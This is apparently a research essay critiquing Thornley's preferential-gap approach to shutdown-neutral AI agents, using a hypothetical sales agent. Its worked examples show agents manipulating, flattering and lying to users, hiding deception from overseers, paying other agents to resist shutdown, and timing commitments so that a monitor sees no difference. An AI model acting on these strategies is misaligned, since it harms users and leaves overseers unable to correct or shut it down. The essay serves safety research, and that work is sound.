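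The condition is easier to defend as a design choice. Thornley describes the project as constructive decision theory, which uses ideas from decision theory to design and train agents. For that purpose it doesn't matter much whether every rational agent would refuse costly shifts, as long as this one does. Thornley also reports another derivation of Neutrality, from unpublished work by Sami Petersen. It uses a principle that groups together outcomes with no gap between them, and says that the agent prefers X to Y if X does at least as well within each group and better within one. O and C are groups of this kind, so the principle gives the result for the sales agent almost immediately. But someone who doubts the costly-shift condition will probably doubt this principle too.

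### Comparing gains in different classes

Neutrality can't say whether the sales agent should choose Inform or Demonstrate, and an agent that chose at random in every such case would not be much use. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent chooses X over Y if both give some chance to the same finite set of classes and

Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is what X yields given class i, and uᵢ measures how good that is for the agent. (Thornley's formula uses lengths instead of classes.) An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of class i given the act, but Neutrality+ leaves that probability out. If a sale counts equally in both classes, Inform scores 2 + 10 = 12, Persuade scores 1 + 9 = 10 and Demonstrate scores 1 + 14 = 15, so the agent demonstrates.

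The sum makes sense only if the designer has settled how much a sale in C counts against a sale in O. Thornley does this with a method adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Offer the agent two lotteries, each with an even chance of O and C:

- one sale if the user ends up in O, and none if they end up in C;
- no sales if the user ends up in O, and one if they end up in C.

If the agent is indifferent between the two classes, a sale counts equally in both. The designer trains it to choose at random between them and to switch reliably to whichever one gets better. The designer wants this indifference because it lets the agent trade a gain in one class against a loss in the other.

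The derivation of Neutrality+ also assumes that preferences are transitive and that a weak relative of Independence holds for indifference. The choice between Demonstrate and Inform illustrates the derivation. Demonstrate yields one sale in O and fourteen in C. A slightly worse lottery yields one and thirteen, with an even chance of each class. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Demonstrate to this lottery. Moving two of the lottery's sales from C to O leaves three and eleven, and the agent is indifferent to the move because sales count equally in both classes. The adjusted lottery yields more sales in each class than Inform, which yields two and ten, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Inform. Transitivity then implies that the agent prefers Demonstrate to Inform.

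Sales need not count equally. If the designer thinks that the user would have a 0.1 chance of ending up in C without any manipulation, they can train the agent to treat nine extra sales in C as worth one in O. The agent then behaves as if the chance of C were fixed at 0.1:

| Action | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 12 | 2.8 |
| Persuade | 10 | 1.8 |
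| Demonstrate | 15 | 2.3 |

Inform now ranks first. Persuade scores lower than Inform under any positive weights because it does worse in both classes. Its score no longer includes the 6.4 sales it gained by shifting the user to C.

The agent can know that persuasion would change the user and still act like a salesperson who thinks no one can influence customers' tastes. Thornley also notes that once every available act gives some chance to every length, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over its options. The same holds for classes, so the gaps affect the agent's choices indirectly, by making it ignore how likely each class is.

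The weights are harder to choose for people's preferences than for shutdown times. Thornley proves that a single suitable indifference fixes the relative scale of two lengths, so 1,000 classes would need only 999 such indifferences. But someone has to decide which differences in preference separate the classes, and how likely each class would be without manipulation. Shutdown times at least have an agreed order and can be distinguished with a clock.

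### When an act makes one class certain

Suppose that Inform makes O certain and Persuade makes C certain. The two lotteries have no class in common, so the agent has no preference between them. By Maximality it chooses at random, so it sometimes manipulates. This is true however much worse persuading is for the agent's goal. Even if Inform made two sales and Persuade made none, the gap would remain, and the agent would sometimes change a person's preferences without making any sales.

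It doesn't help if the acts share only one of the two classes. Thornley's proof for this case uses a cycle of lotteries. In the version below, classes replace lengths, and each column is one of three equally likely states of the world. "O3" means the user ends up in O and the agent makes three sales.

| Lottery | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O3 | O3 | O3 |
| 2 | O2 | O2 | C5 |
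| 3 | O1 | C4 | C4 |
| 4 | C3 | C3 | C3 |
| 5 | O5 | C2 | C2 |
| 6 | O4 | O4 | C1 |

Lottery 1 seems better than lottery 2, because it does better in two worlds and there is a gap in the third. But lottery 2 seems better than lottery 3 for the same reason, and so on down to lottery 6, which seems better than lottery 1. An agent that followed this pattern would have circular preferences. Thornley assumes that agents avoid such circles, and that if they had any preferences between lotteries sharing only some lengths, they would have them in clear cases like these. Together, these assumptions imply that agents have no preferences between such lotteries. So the sales agent would also choose at random between an act that guaranteed O and an act that left both classes possible.

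Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces such choices, because it never gives any length a probability of zero. An agent that updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability from zero, however strong the evidence. If it gave zero probability to shutdown at a certain time, it might bet everything it had against shutdown at that time, for no possible gain. In a footnote, *The Shutdown Problem* describes the probabilities a competent agent needs as "regular", meaning that only contradictions get probability 0 and only logical truths get probability 1.

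In one way the reply is stronger for human preferences. An agent has more reason to doubt that it has changed someone's mind than that it has disabled a switch, because people often respond to persuasion in unexpected ways. But the reply requires a limited number of classes. If every distinct preference is its own class and preferences vary continuously, there are uncountably many classes, and no probability distribution can give all of them a positive probability. The designer would have to group preferences into fewer classes, and the agent would then have no gap between outcomes in which the person's preferences differ but belong to the same class.

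Real software may also round a tiny probability down to zero, or never consider the possibility at all. An agent that gives the user a 0.001 chance of resisting its persuasion reliably informs the user, but it would abruptly switch to choosing at random if it rounded that chance to zero and assumed that informing won't change the user's preferences.

Small probabilities cause trouble even when the agent takes them into account. In a comment on *The Shutdown Problem*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that the agent's behaviour depends on what it expects in extremely unlikely situations, which training would never sample. For the sales agent, one such situation is a user who remains in O after a campaign that almost always works. The agent gives its expected sales to that user as much weight as it would if the campaign usually failed. Thornley answers that expected-utility maximisers also have to consider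 unlikely situations, and that both kinds of agent can rely on heuristics, such as a rule against giving anything up to shift probability. Such a rule would probably work in ordinary sales conversations, but it is less reassuring if the agent learned it only from cases where shifting probability was obviously wasteful.

### When influence costs nothing

Another reader of *The Shutdown Problem* asked about an agent that is extremely good at persuasion. It could finish a sentence in two ways that advance its task equally, but one would leave the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. The reader suggested that, with enough such sentences, the agent might talk its users out of shutting it down without making any extra effort. Thornley replied that people might arrange things so that preventing shutdown always requires the agent to give something up, but conceded that the example suggests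 this won't always be possible. Even then, the agent would have no preference between the two endings, so it would choose at random and wouldn't reliably delay shutdown instead of hastening it.

The same thing happens with people's preferences. If two phrasings lead to equal sales in O and equal sales in C, neither does worse in any class, so Neutrality doesn't rule either out. If the more manipulative phrasing made C more likely and C brought more sales, an agent that maximised expected sales would choose that phrasing every time. The neutral agent would choose it only some of the time, and not in order to increase sales.

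How often the agent flatters the user depends on the phrasings available. If nine out of ten equally good phrasings are flattering, and the agent is equally likely to pick each one, it flatters the user about 90% of the time. Even if only one in ten is flattering, the chance of at least one flattering reply in a conversation of twenty replies is about 88%. Thornley's definition also allows uneven choices, so an agent that flatters in 99% of cases still lacks a reliable preference. Random choice protects people best when the options the agent picks among push them in different directions and the effects roughly cancel out. Flattery doesn't cancel out in this way, because insulting the user is rarely an equally good way to make a sale.

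This is a bigger problem for manipulation than for resisting shutdown. Blocking an off switch takes some effort, but a manipulative sentence can be as short as an honest one. It may also help make the sale whether or not the user's preferences change, and then it isn't costly in the sense that Neutrality requires.

Where the phrasings really are equal, a small disadvantage to one settles the choice. Thornley points out that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown would give an agent a reason not to resist in more situations. Suppose that training gives the sales agent a slight dislike of flattery, worth a hundredth of a sale. In an ordinary maximiser, the extra sales in C would outweigh it. The neutral agent ignores the gain from making C more likely, so the dislike makes it choose the plain phrasing every time it recognises the other one as flattery.

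## Benefits of manipulation that the gap does not cover

Persuading customers is part of a sales agent's job, whereas resisting shutdown takes most agents away from their task. A manipulative pitch can sell more than an honest one even if both would leave the customer with the same preferences, and a gap between O and C does not discourage manipulation in that case.

### What a class has to capture

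*Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticizes neutral agents by comparing them to a tax dodger who ignores that paying taxes makes jail less likely, which is the same mistake as in Joyce's windshield case. But the designer wants the sales agent to reason this way about its user's preferences.

An agent that reasons case by case ignores only the effects an act has by changing which case comes about. The tax dodger would still pay if the tax office fined non-payers more than they owed, whether or not it jailed them, because not paying would then leave the dodger worse off in both cases.

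This suggests a test for whether a gap will work. The test isn't Thornley's, and the sales figures used to illustrate it are invented. The expected gain from a manipulative act M over an honest act H has two parts:

- gain from shifting classes = Σᵢ [pᵢ(M) − pᵢ(H)] × vᵢ(H)
- gain within classes = Σᵢ pᵢ(M) × [vᵢ(M) − vᵢ(H)]

Here pᵢ(M) is the chance of class i if the agent does M, and vᵢ(M) is the average number of sales in that class if it does M. For Persuade and Inform, the shift is worth 6.4 sales and the gain within classes is −1. A neutral agent ignores the 6.4 and counts only the −1.

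A global gap removes the incentive to manipulate only where the class captures everything through which manipulation helps the agent, so that within each class, manipulating the user only makes the agent worse off. If manipulation would still benefit the agent when the user will end up in the same class whatever it does, the gap hasn't removed the incentive.

When manipulation has benefits that the gap does not cover, the severity of the problem depends on how well manipulation does in each class. If it does better in one class and worse in another, Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and under Neutrality+ the agent adds up the results across classes. If manipulation does at least as well in every class and better in one, Neutrality alone makes the agent manipulate every time.

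### Changing the user sooner

Suppose a user who comes to want the product after an honest description does so on day 9, but Persuade changes the user on day 1. A changed user buys 2.5 more units a day than an unchanged one, so the eight extra days add 20 sales. Persuade now makes 29 sales in C instead of 9, and still makes 1 in O. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, Persuade scores 1 + 29 = 30 and Inform scores 2 + 10 = 12, so the agent persuades.

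With weights of 0.9 for O and 0.1 for C, the agent still prefers Persuade, which scores 3.8 to Inform's 2.8. It would prefer Inform only if the designer gave C a weight below 0.05. In expected sales, Persuade is now ahead by 23.4. The gap removes 6.4 of that lead, as before, and leaves 17.

Shutdown avoids this problem because the length of a run already says when the shutdown happened. A person's final preferences don't say when they acquired them. The designer can fix this by putting the date of the change into the class:

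| Action | Sales if the user never changes | Sales if the user changes on day 9 | Sales if the user changes on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Persuade | 1 | 9 | 29 |

The last column assumes that a user who changed on day 1 after an honest description would buy as much as one the agent had persuaded. Persuade is now worse by one sale in every class, so a neutral agent informs the user instead. The closest published version of this redrawing is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposed schedule of instructions, which is dated in the same way.

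The dates have to be fairly exact. If the designer recorded only the week of the change, the agent could still gain up to 17.5 sales by bringing the change forward within the week. Even if the designer recorded the day, the agent could gain nearly 2.5 sales, more than the one sale it gives up by persuading. In this example, the recorded intervals would have to be shorter than about ten hours to keep the gain below one sale.

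### Changing the user and changing them back

Now suppose the agent can make the user crave the product for an afternoon. The user signs a contract for eight deliveries that afternoon. By the next morning, they want only what they wanted before, either because the craving wore off or because the agent calmed them down so that they wouldn't cancel.

Judged by final preferences, this outcome belongs to O and contains 8 sales. An honest description would have led to O with 2. If both acts were certain to leave the user in O, the agent would prefer the contract, because it prefers more sales within a class. If each act leaves some chance of C, with 10 sales there for Inform and 9 for the contract, Neutrality+ still favours the contract, because its sales across the two classes sum to 8 + 9 = 17, compared with 2 + 10 = 12 for Inform.

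Thornley's setting has no such round trip, because shutdown ends the run. To cover a round trip in preferences, the class has to contain the whole sequence (original preferences, then changed ones for an afternoon, then the original ones again). With the class defined this way, causing the craving takes effort and gains the agent nothing, because the agent could have sold the same eight deliveries if the user had developed the craving unaided.

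Gaps between histories of preferences can stop an agent from giving something up to make people vulnerable, but they give it no reason to avoid exploiting people who are already vulnerable. The agent would still exploit a craving it hadn't caused, and might even prefer to, since the sales it can make during the afternoon are a gain within the class. Similarly, the airline assistants described earlier pushed a $150 voucher on a customer whose shortage of money they hadn't caused.

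### Lies and pressure

An agent can also deceive a user without changing the user's preferences. Suppose the agent falsely tells a user who sleeps badly that the product cures insomnia. The user wants a good night's sleep both before and after the lie. If the lie makes 5 sales in O and 12 in C, while Inform makes 2 and 10, lying does better in both classes, so Neutrality makes the agent lie whatever weights the designer has chosen.

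The user's preferences have changed in one sense, since they now want the product more as a means. A designer could define the classes by such preferences, but honest information changes them too. Someone who learns that a mattress is firm may want it more or less than before, without changing their mind about what makes a good mattress. If the classes separated people by which products they wanted, the agent would have no more reason to correct a mistake about the mattress than to cause one.

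Much of the bad behaviour in the experiments described earlier took this route. The booking assistant told users their failed bookings had gone through, and the sales pitches misdescribed products, but neither changed what users wanted. Even with gaps between outcomes that differed in users' basic preferences, those models would still have benefited from this behaviour.

Adding beliefs to the class covers the lie about insomnia, because the agent gains nothing by telling the user about the cure if the user is going to believe in it anyway. But pressure doesn't require a false belief. An agent might make cancelling a subscription take a forty-minute phone call. The user still wants to cancel and has no false beliefs about the call, but keeps paying. To cover this case, the class would have to include what the user chooses as well as what they want and believe.

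Choices also matter because people have preferential gaps of their own. Someone torn between two careers can be pushed into either without any change in their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that steer people towards particular careers or ways of organising society before those people have formed a preference, and an agent could do this without changing what they prefer.

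Work on shutdown has tended to treat honesty as a separate requirement. When Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015, they asked for agents that tolerate being switched off and also don't manipulate or deceive their programmers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets aside the second condition, along with the repair and upkeep of safety measures, to concentrate on the first.

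The design in *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, doesn't use gaps but has the same difficulty. Its agent maximises the sum of two scores: how well it would do its normal task if something outside the agent fixed the human's instruction as "carry on", and how well it would shut down if the instruction were fixed as "stop". Because both instructions are hypothetical, the agent gains nothing from changing the actual one. Unlike a neutral agent, it also needn't give every instruction a positive probability. But the proof that such an agent stays under control assumes that its behaviour "ensures vigilance", which means roughly that the human will say "stop" when they ought to. An agent that gains nothing from the instruction itself might still mislead the person who gives it for some other reason.

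### Other people

The classes so far describe only one user. But if the agent persuades a popular reviewer to praise the product, it can sell to the reviewer's readers without changing the user. Suppose this takes effort that would otherwise have made one sale, and brings in four others. The agent then makes 5 sales in O and 13 in C, compared with 2 and 10 for Inform, so Neutrality again requires the manipulation.

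The designer could add the reviewer to the classes. The agent would then have no incentive to spend resources on changing the reviewer, but it might instead manipulate the readers, or an official who decides whether the product can stay on sale. The classes would have to cover everyone whose preferences, beliefs or choices could help the agent sell, and the agent may identify people the designer missed.

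Other people could also pay the agent to manipulate its user. *The Shutdown Problem* raises the possibility that agents like Thornley's are easy for others to manipulate, because a very small payment might get them to do something undesirable. The sales agent, for example, refuses to persuade the user only because persuading would lose it one sale in each class. If an advertiser offered it the equivalent of 1.1 sales to persuade the user, whether or not the persuasion worked, it would make 2.1 in O and 10.1 in C. Both are more than the 2 and 10 it gets from Inform, so it would always accept. An agent that disliked changing its user would at least ask for a higher price.

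One reader of the post suggested that two of Thornley's agents might make a similar arrangement, paying each other to resist shutdown. Thornley agreed that this was a real concern. If agent A's goals benefit from agent B staying switched on, A may do better by compensating B for resisting, no matter when A itself shuts down. A's gap applies only to the timing of its own shutdown. Thornley took some consolation in the fact that A wouldn't spend resources on hiding the offer, so people could notice it and shut A down, which would end B's payments for resisting.

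An agent might also create or hire helpers. Thornley concedes in another discussion that preferences only between same-length trajectories don't by themselves rule this out, because the agent will create helpers if doing so looks good enough given each possible length. Thornley's reassurance is that the easiest helper to make is a perfect copy, which would have the same gaps, while a capable helper without them would probably need its own training process. That reassurance seems weaker for a sales agent that can hire existing models. If the cheapest copywriter on the market is an ordinary sales maximiser, the agent has no preference against the changes the copywriter makes to users, so it won't pay extra for one that doesn't make them.

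### Deception that also prevents shutdown

The original shutdown proposal has a version of this problem too. In a comment on *The Shutdown Problem*, Greenblatt argues that an agent will often avoid shutdown as a side effect of tricking people, manipulating them or hiding things from them. If people don't know what an agent is doing, they have no reason to shut it down, and they are also less able to obstruct its plans in other ways. A neutral agent ignores the first benefit of secrecy but has no reason to ignore the second. Even if the time of shutdown is fixed, the agent may do better if people don't know what it is doing until then.

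The post would count this as "incidental" button-manipulation, because the agent isn't deceiving anyone in order to avoid shutdown. Greenblatt thinks the word is misleading, and this seems right if you compare the deception with Thornley's own examples. In the post, an agent sets up a lemonade stand in the best place for sales, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. The 2025 paper uses a paperclip factory instead. In both examples, if the button had been somewhere else, the agent would have left it alone and people could still have pressed it.

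Thornley's remedy for the factory is to provide several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. Neither this nor moving the button would help against deception, because people who believe the lie think all is well and won't want to shut the agent down. Thornley also hopes that accidental resistance will be manageable because the agent isn't trying to undermine anyone's efforts to control it. But a deceptive agent is trying to stop people finding something out, so it has a reason to hide the truth better if they look harder.

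Thornley replied to Greenblatt that if the agent openly does what it wants and people let it continue, that is evidence that they are willing to cooperate. So given a late shutdown, acting openly may look better to the agent than acting in secret. Greenblatt answered that it is very unclear why people would fail to shut down an agent that was openly behaving badly. He later asked about cases where the agent could seize great power and people no longer understood what was going on. In such cases, the agent's survival would be little evidence that people were willing to cooperate. Thornley agreed that it isn't clear how often these unlikely situations would favour openness.

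Greenblatt also considered a way to make openness worthwhile for the agent. People could commit, with some tiny probability, to leaving the agent switched on and letting it do whatever it liked. If shutdown came late, the most likely explanation would then be that this commitment had taken effect, and the agent would have nothing to hide. Greenblatt doesn't recommend this, partly because anyone who could make an agent care about such remote possibilities could use them to make it safe more simply. Greenblatt presented the whole objection as a worst case, which needn't be realistic to show that the guarantee has exceptions.

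The 2025 paper discusses a related exception and credits Greenblatt and Christian Tarsney with suggesting such cases. Suppose an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, while an agent that resists makes 0 if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late. The last figure is 10 because an agent that resisted and survived would conclude that it was powerful. Neither option is at least as good as the other in both cases, so Neutrality doesn't make the agent allow shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer token resistance, which in the worked example raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

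That reply works when the agent gains only by learning about its own power. It doesn't address Greenblatt's original case, where secrecy helps because it keeps people from interfering. A token effort at secrecy would soon fail, and the agent would lose that benefit.

The objection is even stronger when the classes concern people's preferences. Given a certain shutdown time, secrecy helps the agent only if people who discovered the truth would obstruct it without switching it off. That may be uncommon, because switching it off is the obvious response. But a customer who catches a seller lying will usually stop buying, complain or warn their friends, and can do all of this without any change in their preferences. So a sales agent that lies to make sales within O also has a reason, within O, to hide the lie.

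### Classes drawn by everyone's full history

A designer might respond by putting two outcomes in the same class only if, at every moment, each person has the same preferences, holds the same beliefs and makes the same choices in both. Manipulation works by changing what people want, believe or choose, so within one of these classes it would take effort without benefiting the agent. The new classes would therefore close all four routes.

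Unfortunately, a sale is also a choice, so a class that fixes what everyone chooses also fixes how many sales the agent makes. Outcomes in the same class then never differ in sales, and the agent has no preference between outcomes in different classes, so it no longer cares about sales at all. It could only rank outcomes by something like the resources it uses, and then honest selling would just use up resources too. Given that the user is going to buy two units, the agent does better if it hasn't spent an hour describing them, so a neutral agent would do as little as possible.

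The same happens with approval, votes and anything else that consists of people's choices. It also happens with a more physical goal, such as growing wheat, if anyone weighs the harvest. That person would believe different things after a large harvest than after a small one, so the two outcomes would fall into different classes and the agent couldn't rank them. It could rank different amounts of wheat only if nobody noticed the difference or it appeared after the record ended. If the designer ended the record before the harvest, the agent would have a reason to grow more wheat, but the gap wouldn't cover anyone it manipulated after the record ended.

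Suppose the designer records everything except purchases. The agent can then prefer ten sales to two when everyone wants and believes the same things in both cases. It might try to keep the website working and pack the orders on time. But it can also gain from the forty-minute phone call, if the decision to go on paying counts as a purchase. If the designer leaves a choice out of the class so that the agent can work for it, the agent may also obtain that choice by pressure. This class still improves on those drawn by final preferences, since it covers the quick change, the round trip and the lie about insomnia. However, it also removes any incentive to spend resources on giving people accurate information, which is a serious loss in a sales agent.

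Very detailed classes are also hard for the agent to reason about. One user with two possible tastes and one belief that may be true or false, recorded daily for ten days, has more than a million possible histories. For each one, the agent has to estimate how well every available act would do. For example, it might have to estimate how much an honest description would have sold to a user who somehow took it for a promise to cure insomnia. If the history includes the words the user heard, only one of the agent's acts may fit it. The acts then share few classes or none, and the agent is back to choosing at random. The designer could borrow the method in *Human Control* and suppose that something outside the agent had fixed the user's history. But if that history includes the user's purchases, every act yields the same sales, so the agent still can't rank its acts by sales.

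The designer wants the agent to care about sales it makes by informing people and not about sales it makes by misleading them, but a gap between outcomes in which the agent has manipulated someone and outcomes in which it hasn't would not achieve this. It would require a definition of manipulation, which gaps were supposed to make unnecessary. Even with a perfect definition it would fail, because an agent that knows what it is doing determines which of these two classes of outcome comes about when it decides whether to manipulate. Its honest and dishonest options would have no class in common, so it would have no preference between them and would sometimes choose to manipulate.

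## Timing manipulation to match good or bad news

A neutral agent ignores how likely each class of outcomes is but cares how well it does on average within each one. It can therefore gain by moving its bad cases from one class to another, just as a school can raise its average exam mark by persuading its weakest pupils not to sit the exam. So the agent may want to control when a person's preferences change, even if it doesn't care how often they do.

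### Gillen's example

Jeremy Gillen, a critic of Thornley's approach, built a small example of this for shutdown. An agent first observes whether it is lucky, which it is 90% of the time. It can then shut itself down or carry on, which leads to a lucky or unlucky run depending on what it observed. It prefers a lucky run to an unlucky one, and has a gap between shutdown and either kind of run. If by default it shuts down half the time, whatever it has observed, the results are 45% lucky runs, 5% unlucky runs and 50% shutdowns.

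The agent can do better if it can commit itself before it learns whether it is lucky. It commits to shutting down whenever it is unlucky, and 44.4% of the time when it is lucky. Shutdowns after bad luck now make up 10% of all cases, and shutdowns after good luck make up 40% (0.9 × 0.444). The total is still 50%, so an overseer who only counted shutdowns would see no difference. But the agent is now lucky in every case where it keeps running. It does better given a long run and no worse given shutdown, so Neutrality requires it to make the commitment.

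This can be applied to manipulation by replacing shutdown with a change in the user's preferences. This adaptation isn't Gillen's, and the sales figures are invented. Suppose a magazine is about to review the sales agent's product, with a 90% chance of a good review. A user in O buys ten units after a good review and none after a bad one. A user in C has become devoted to the brand and buys five units after either review. By default, the agent changes the user's preferences half the time.

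Now the agent commits to changing the user after every bad review and after 44.4% of good ones, the latter being slightly less often than before. Average sales in O rise from 9 to 10, and sales in C stay at 5. With equal weights, a Neutrality+ agent counts this as a gain of one sale, so it would give up as much as one sale in total to arrange it, or half a sale in each class.

Gillen's figure of 44.4% keeps the overall rate of shutdown fixed, which makes the improvement hard to dispute. A neutral agent has no reason to keep the rate fixed. As long as it changes the user after every bad review, it can change the user after almost every good one too:

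| Policy | Chance the user changes | Average sales in O | Average sales in C | Expected sales overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 9 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Change after all bad reviews and 44.4% of good ones | 50% | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Change after all bad reviews and 99% of good ones | 99.1% | 10 | 5 | 5.0 |

The neutral agent prefers both commitments to the default and has no preference between them. Yet the last policy changes nearly every user and sells about two fewer units than the default.

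In this example, bad reviews do no harm in C. If users in C also bought ten units after a good review and none after a bad one, the 44.4% policy would lower the average in C from 9 to 8, which cancels the gain in O. But the 99% policy would lower it only to 8.99, because the few bad cases would be averaged with many good ones. The agent would count the 99% policy as a gain of almost one sale, although expected sales would be 9 under all three policies.

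### Earlier versions of the problem

Soares and colleagues described this behaviour in 2015, in an agent with a different design. Their agent gets a bonus if people press its shutdown button, and the bonus is set so that a press is on average as good for the agent as no press. The agent therefore chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because the coin has landed heads whenever the button stays unpressed.

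This is known as "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in criticising evidential decision theory, which roughly recommends whichever act would be the best news. Thornley points out that an agent can manage the news even if it follows causal decision theory, the rival view that acts should be judged by what they bring about. The agent only has to evaluate its results separately for each class, and doesn't need to treat its own choice as evidence.

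Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a site about AI alignment, describes a design closer to Neutrality+. The agent gives a fixed weight of 0.75 to how well it does if the button stays unpressed, and 0.25 to how well it does if the button is pressed. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The button then stays unpressed only if the asteroid misses, so the agent acts as if it had made a collision much less likely. It could likewise buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

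Keeping the weights in line with the real probabilities doesn't help, because the agent may then never settle on a plan. If the chance of pressing starts at 10%, the agent wants to press when the asteroid hits. But that plan raises the chance of pressing to 99%, and at that weight the agent prefers to press only when the asteroid misses. This new plan lowers the chance to 1%, so the agent prefers the first plan again.

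Arbital also describes a fix by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, in which the agent evaluates each case as if something outside the world's normal causes had set the button. The agent would then have no reason to tie the button to the asteroid. But it might treat the actual world as almost impossible, because it can no longer take into account the real correlation between the button and other events.

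An agent could also use people to create the correlation. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses designs in which the agent in effect believes that nobody can press the shutdown button. Such an agent has an incentive to "terrify the user whenever it gets a setback", so that the user presses the button after setbacks. That agent manipulates the user to control a button, but an agent with gaps about preferences would have a more direct reason to manipulate, because the change in the user is what separates the classes.

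### Thornley's robot

Thornley accepts that neutral agents manage the news and gives an example. An agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin toss decides what it can earn at the third. If the toss goes badly, it earns nothing more and shutdown comes late. If the toss goes well, it can earn another $3, but there is an 80% chance that shutdown comes first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the $3 becomes available, reducing the chance of shutdown coming first to 20%.

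| Option | Early shutdown, $2 | Late shutdown, $2 | Late shutdown, $5 | Average given late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

If shutdown comes early, the agent makes $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, the robot raises the average from $2.50 to $3.33 by making the $5 cases a larger share of the late-shutdown cases, so a neutral agent builds it. If the agent waited until after the toss, and resisting then cost it something, it would not resist. This conflict between the advance plan and the later choice also explains why the agent violates Independence.

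The robot keeps the agent running after good news, whereas Gillen's agent shuts down after bad news. A sales agent could do both. It might try to keep users in O after a good review, when they buy most, perhaps by hiding a rival's product.

### Whether advance commitment is hard

Thornley expects managing the news to cause little trouble in practice, mainly because the agent has to bind itself before the news arrives. Afterwards, a neutral agent won't give anything up to resist shutdown, whether the news is good or bad. So it needs a robot or other device to do later what the agent itself would refuse to do.

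A sales agent can easily find such devices. Marketing software, for example, can be set up in minutes to send a message whenever a product's rating falls. The agent may not need the software. Suppose it tells every user in advance that bad reviews come from jealous rivals and that true friends of the brand stand by it. Users who later see a bad review become devoted, and the rest forget the message. Because everyone received the same message, a monitor checking whether the agent treats users differently after bad news would find no difference.

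Some agents wouldn't need a device. Gillen notes that an agent following one proposed decision rule keeps to whatever plan looked best at the start, so it would carry out the manipulation when the time came.

Thornley next argues that commitments cost something. If the robot costs $1, the agent's averages fall to $1 given early shutdown and $2.33 given late shutdown. These sum to $3.33, against $4.50 for not building, so with equal weights a Neutrality+ agent doesn't build. It would build the robot if it cost less than about 42 cents. But a sales agent can reach many users with the effort of one standing message. If ten thousand users read the same review, and one message changes either all of them or none, the commitment raises average sales in O from 90,000 to 100,000. The agent could put a great deal of effort into the message and still gain overall. Its operator could charge it for every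 automatic rule it sets up, but would find it much harder to charge it for a sentence in an ordinary email.

A neutral agent will also choose the cheapest way to commit, and Thornley expects that the cheapest way will be to do it openly. In his example, building the robot openly saves 50 cents compared with building it in secret, but raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. The agent ignores the change in probability and builds the robot openly, so people almost certainly notice and shut the agent down.

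This depends on people responding by shutting the agent down. A user who recognizes the sales agent's manipulation may instead ignore it and stay in O after a bad review, which is the case the agent is trying to avoid. Suppose that, as in the default, half of users change after a good review. If an obvious campaign leads 60% of users to change after a bad review, average sales in O are 9.18. If a hidden campaign leads 90% to change, the average is 9.78. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.6 of a sale on average to hide its campaign. Thornley's reply would apply again if the agent also had gaps about shutdown times and its overseers would switch it off on noticing the manipulation, but they would still have to notice a campaign that the agent had a reason to hide.

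Thornley's last reply concerns agents that can commit easily and in secret. Such an agent would probably commit to shutting itself down immediately on all but the very best news. For each later shutdown time, its results would be close to the best possible, so it would gain little by also resisting shutdown. People can tolerate a machine that nearly always shuts itself down, although it won't be much use. The sales agent's equivalent commitment, however, is the last policy in the first table above, which changes 99.1% of users.

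### Putting the news into the class

One possible repair, which isn't Thornley's, is to include the news in the class. The sales agent would then have four classes, one for each combination of the user's preferences and the review. Changing the user's preferences after a bad review would only move the case from one class to another. A neutral agent ignores such moves, so it wouldn't change them if doing so had any cost. The robot would no longer appeal to the agent either, because if shutdown comes late and the toss has gone well, the agent makes $5 with or without it.

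But the agent would now ignore how its actions affect the chance of a good review, so it wouldn't spend anything on improving the product to earn one. The designer can avoid this by including only news the agent can't influence, like a coin toss or the weather. That excludes much of the news a seller cares about, such as reviews, complaints and what customers tell their friends.

### When reaching a class is good news in itself

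The agent doesn't always need to arrange a correlation between the class and good fortune, because sometimes ending up in a class after a particular act is already good news. For example, in the case Thornley calls "Evidence of Power", described earlier, an agent that resists shutdown and survives concludes that it is powerful. Neutrality doesn't settle whether to resist, but Neutrality+ with equal weights favours resisting, by 10 paperclips (0 + 10) to 4 (1 + 3).

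The sales agent can also learn about its own abilities. Suppose that if Persuade works, the agent concludes that it is good at persuasion and expects to sell five more units to the user's friends. Persuade then yields 1 sale in O and 14 in C. With equal weights, Persuade scores 15 and Inform scores 12, so the agent persuades. With weights of 0.9 on O and 0.1 on C, Persuade scores 2.3 and Inform scores 2.8, so the agent informs.

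Thornley's earlier reply was that an agent resisting shutdown would make only a token effort, which would almost certainly fail. This is much less reassuring for persuasion, where a small effort can work. Suppose a single flattering sentence loses the agent a tenth of a sale and raises the chance of C from 0.1 to 0.4. If so small an effort works, the agent rates its own ability even more highly and expects 15 sales in C. Flattery then beats Inform both with equal weights, where it scores 16.9, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, where it scores 3.21.

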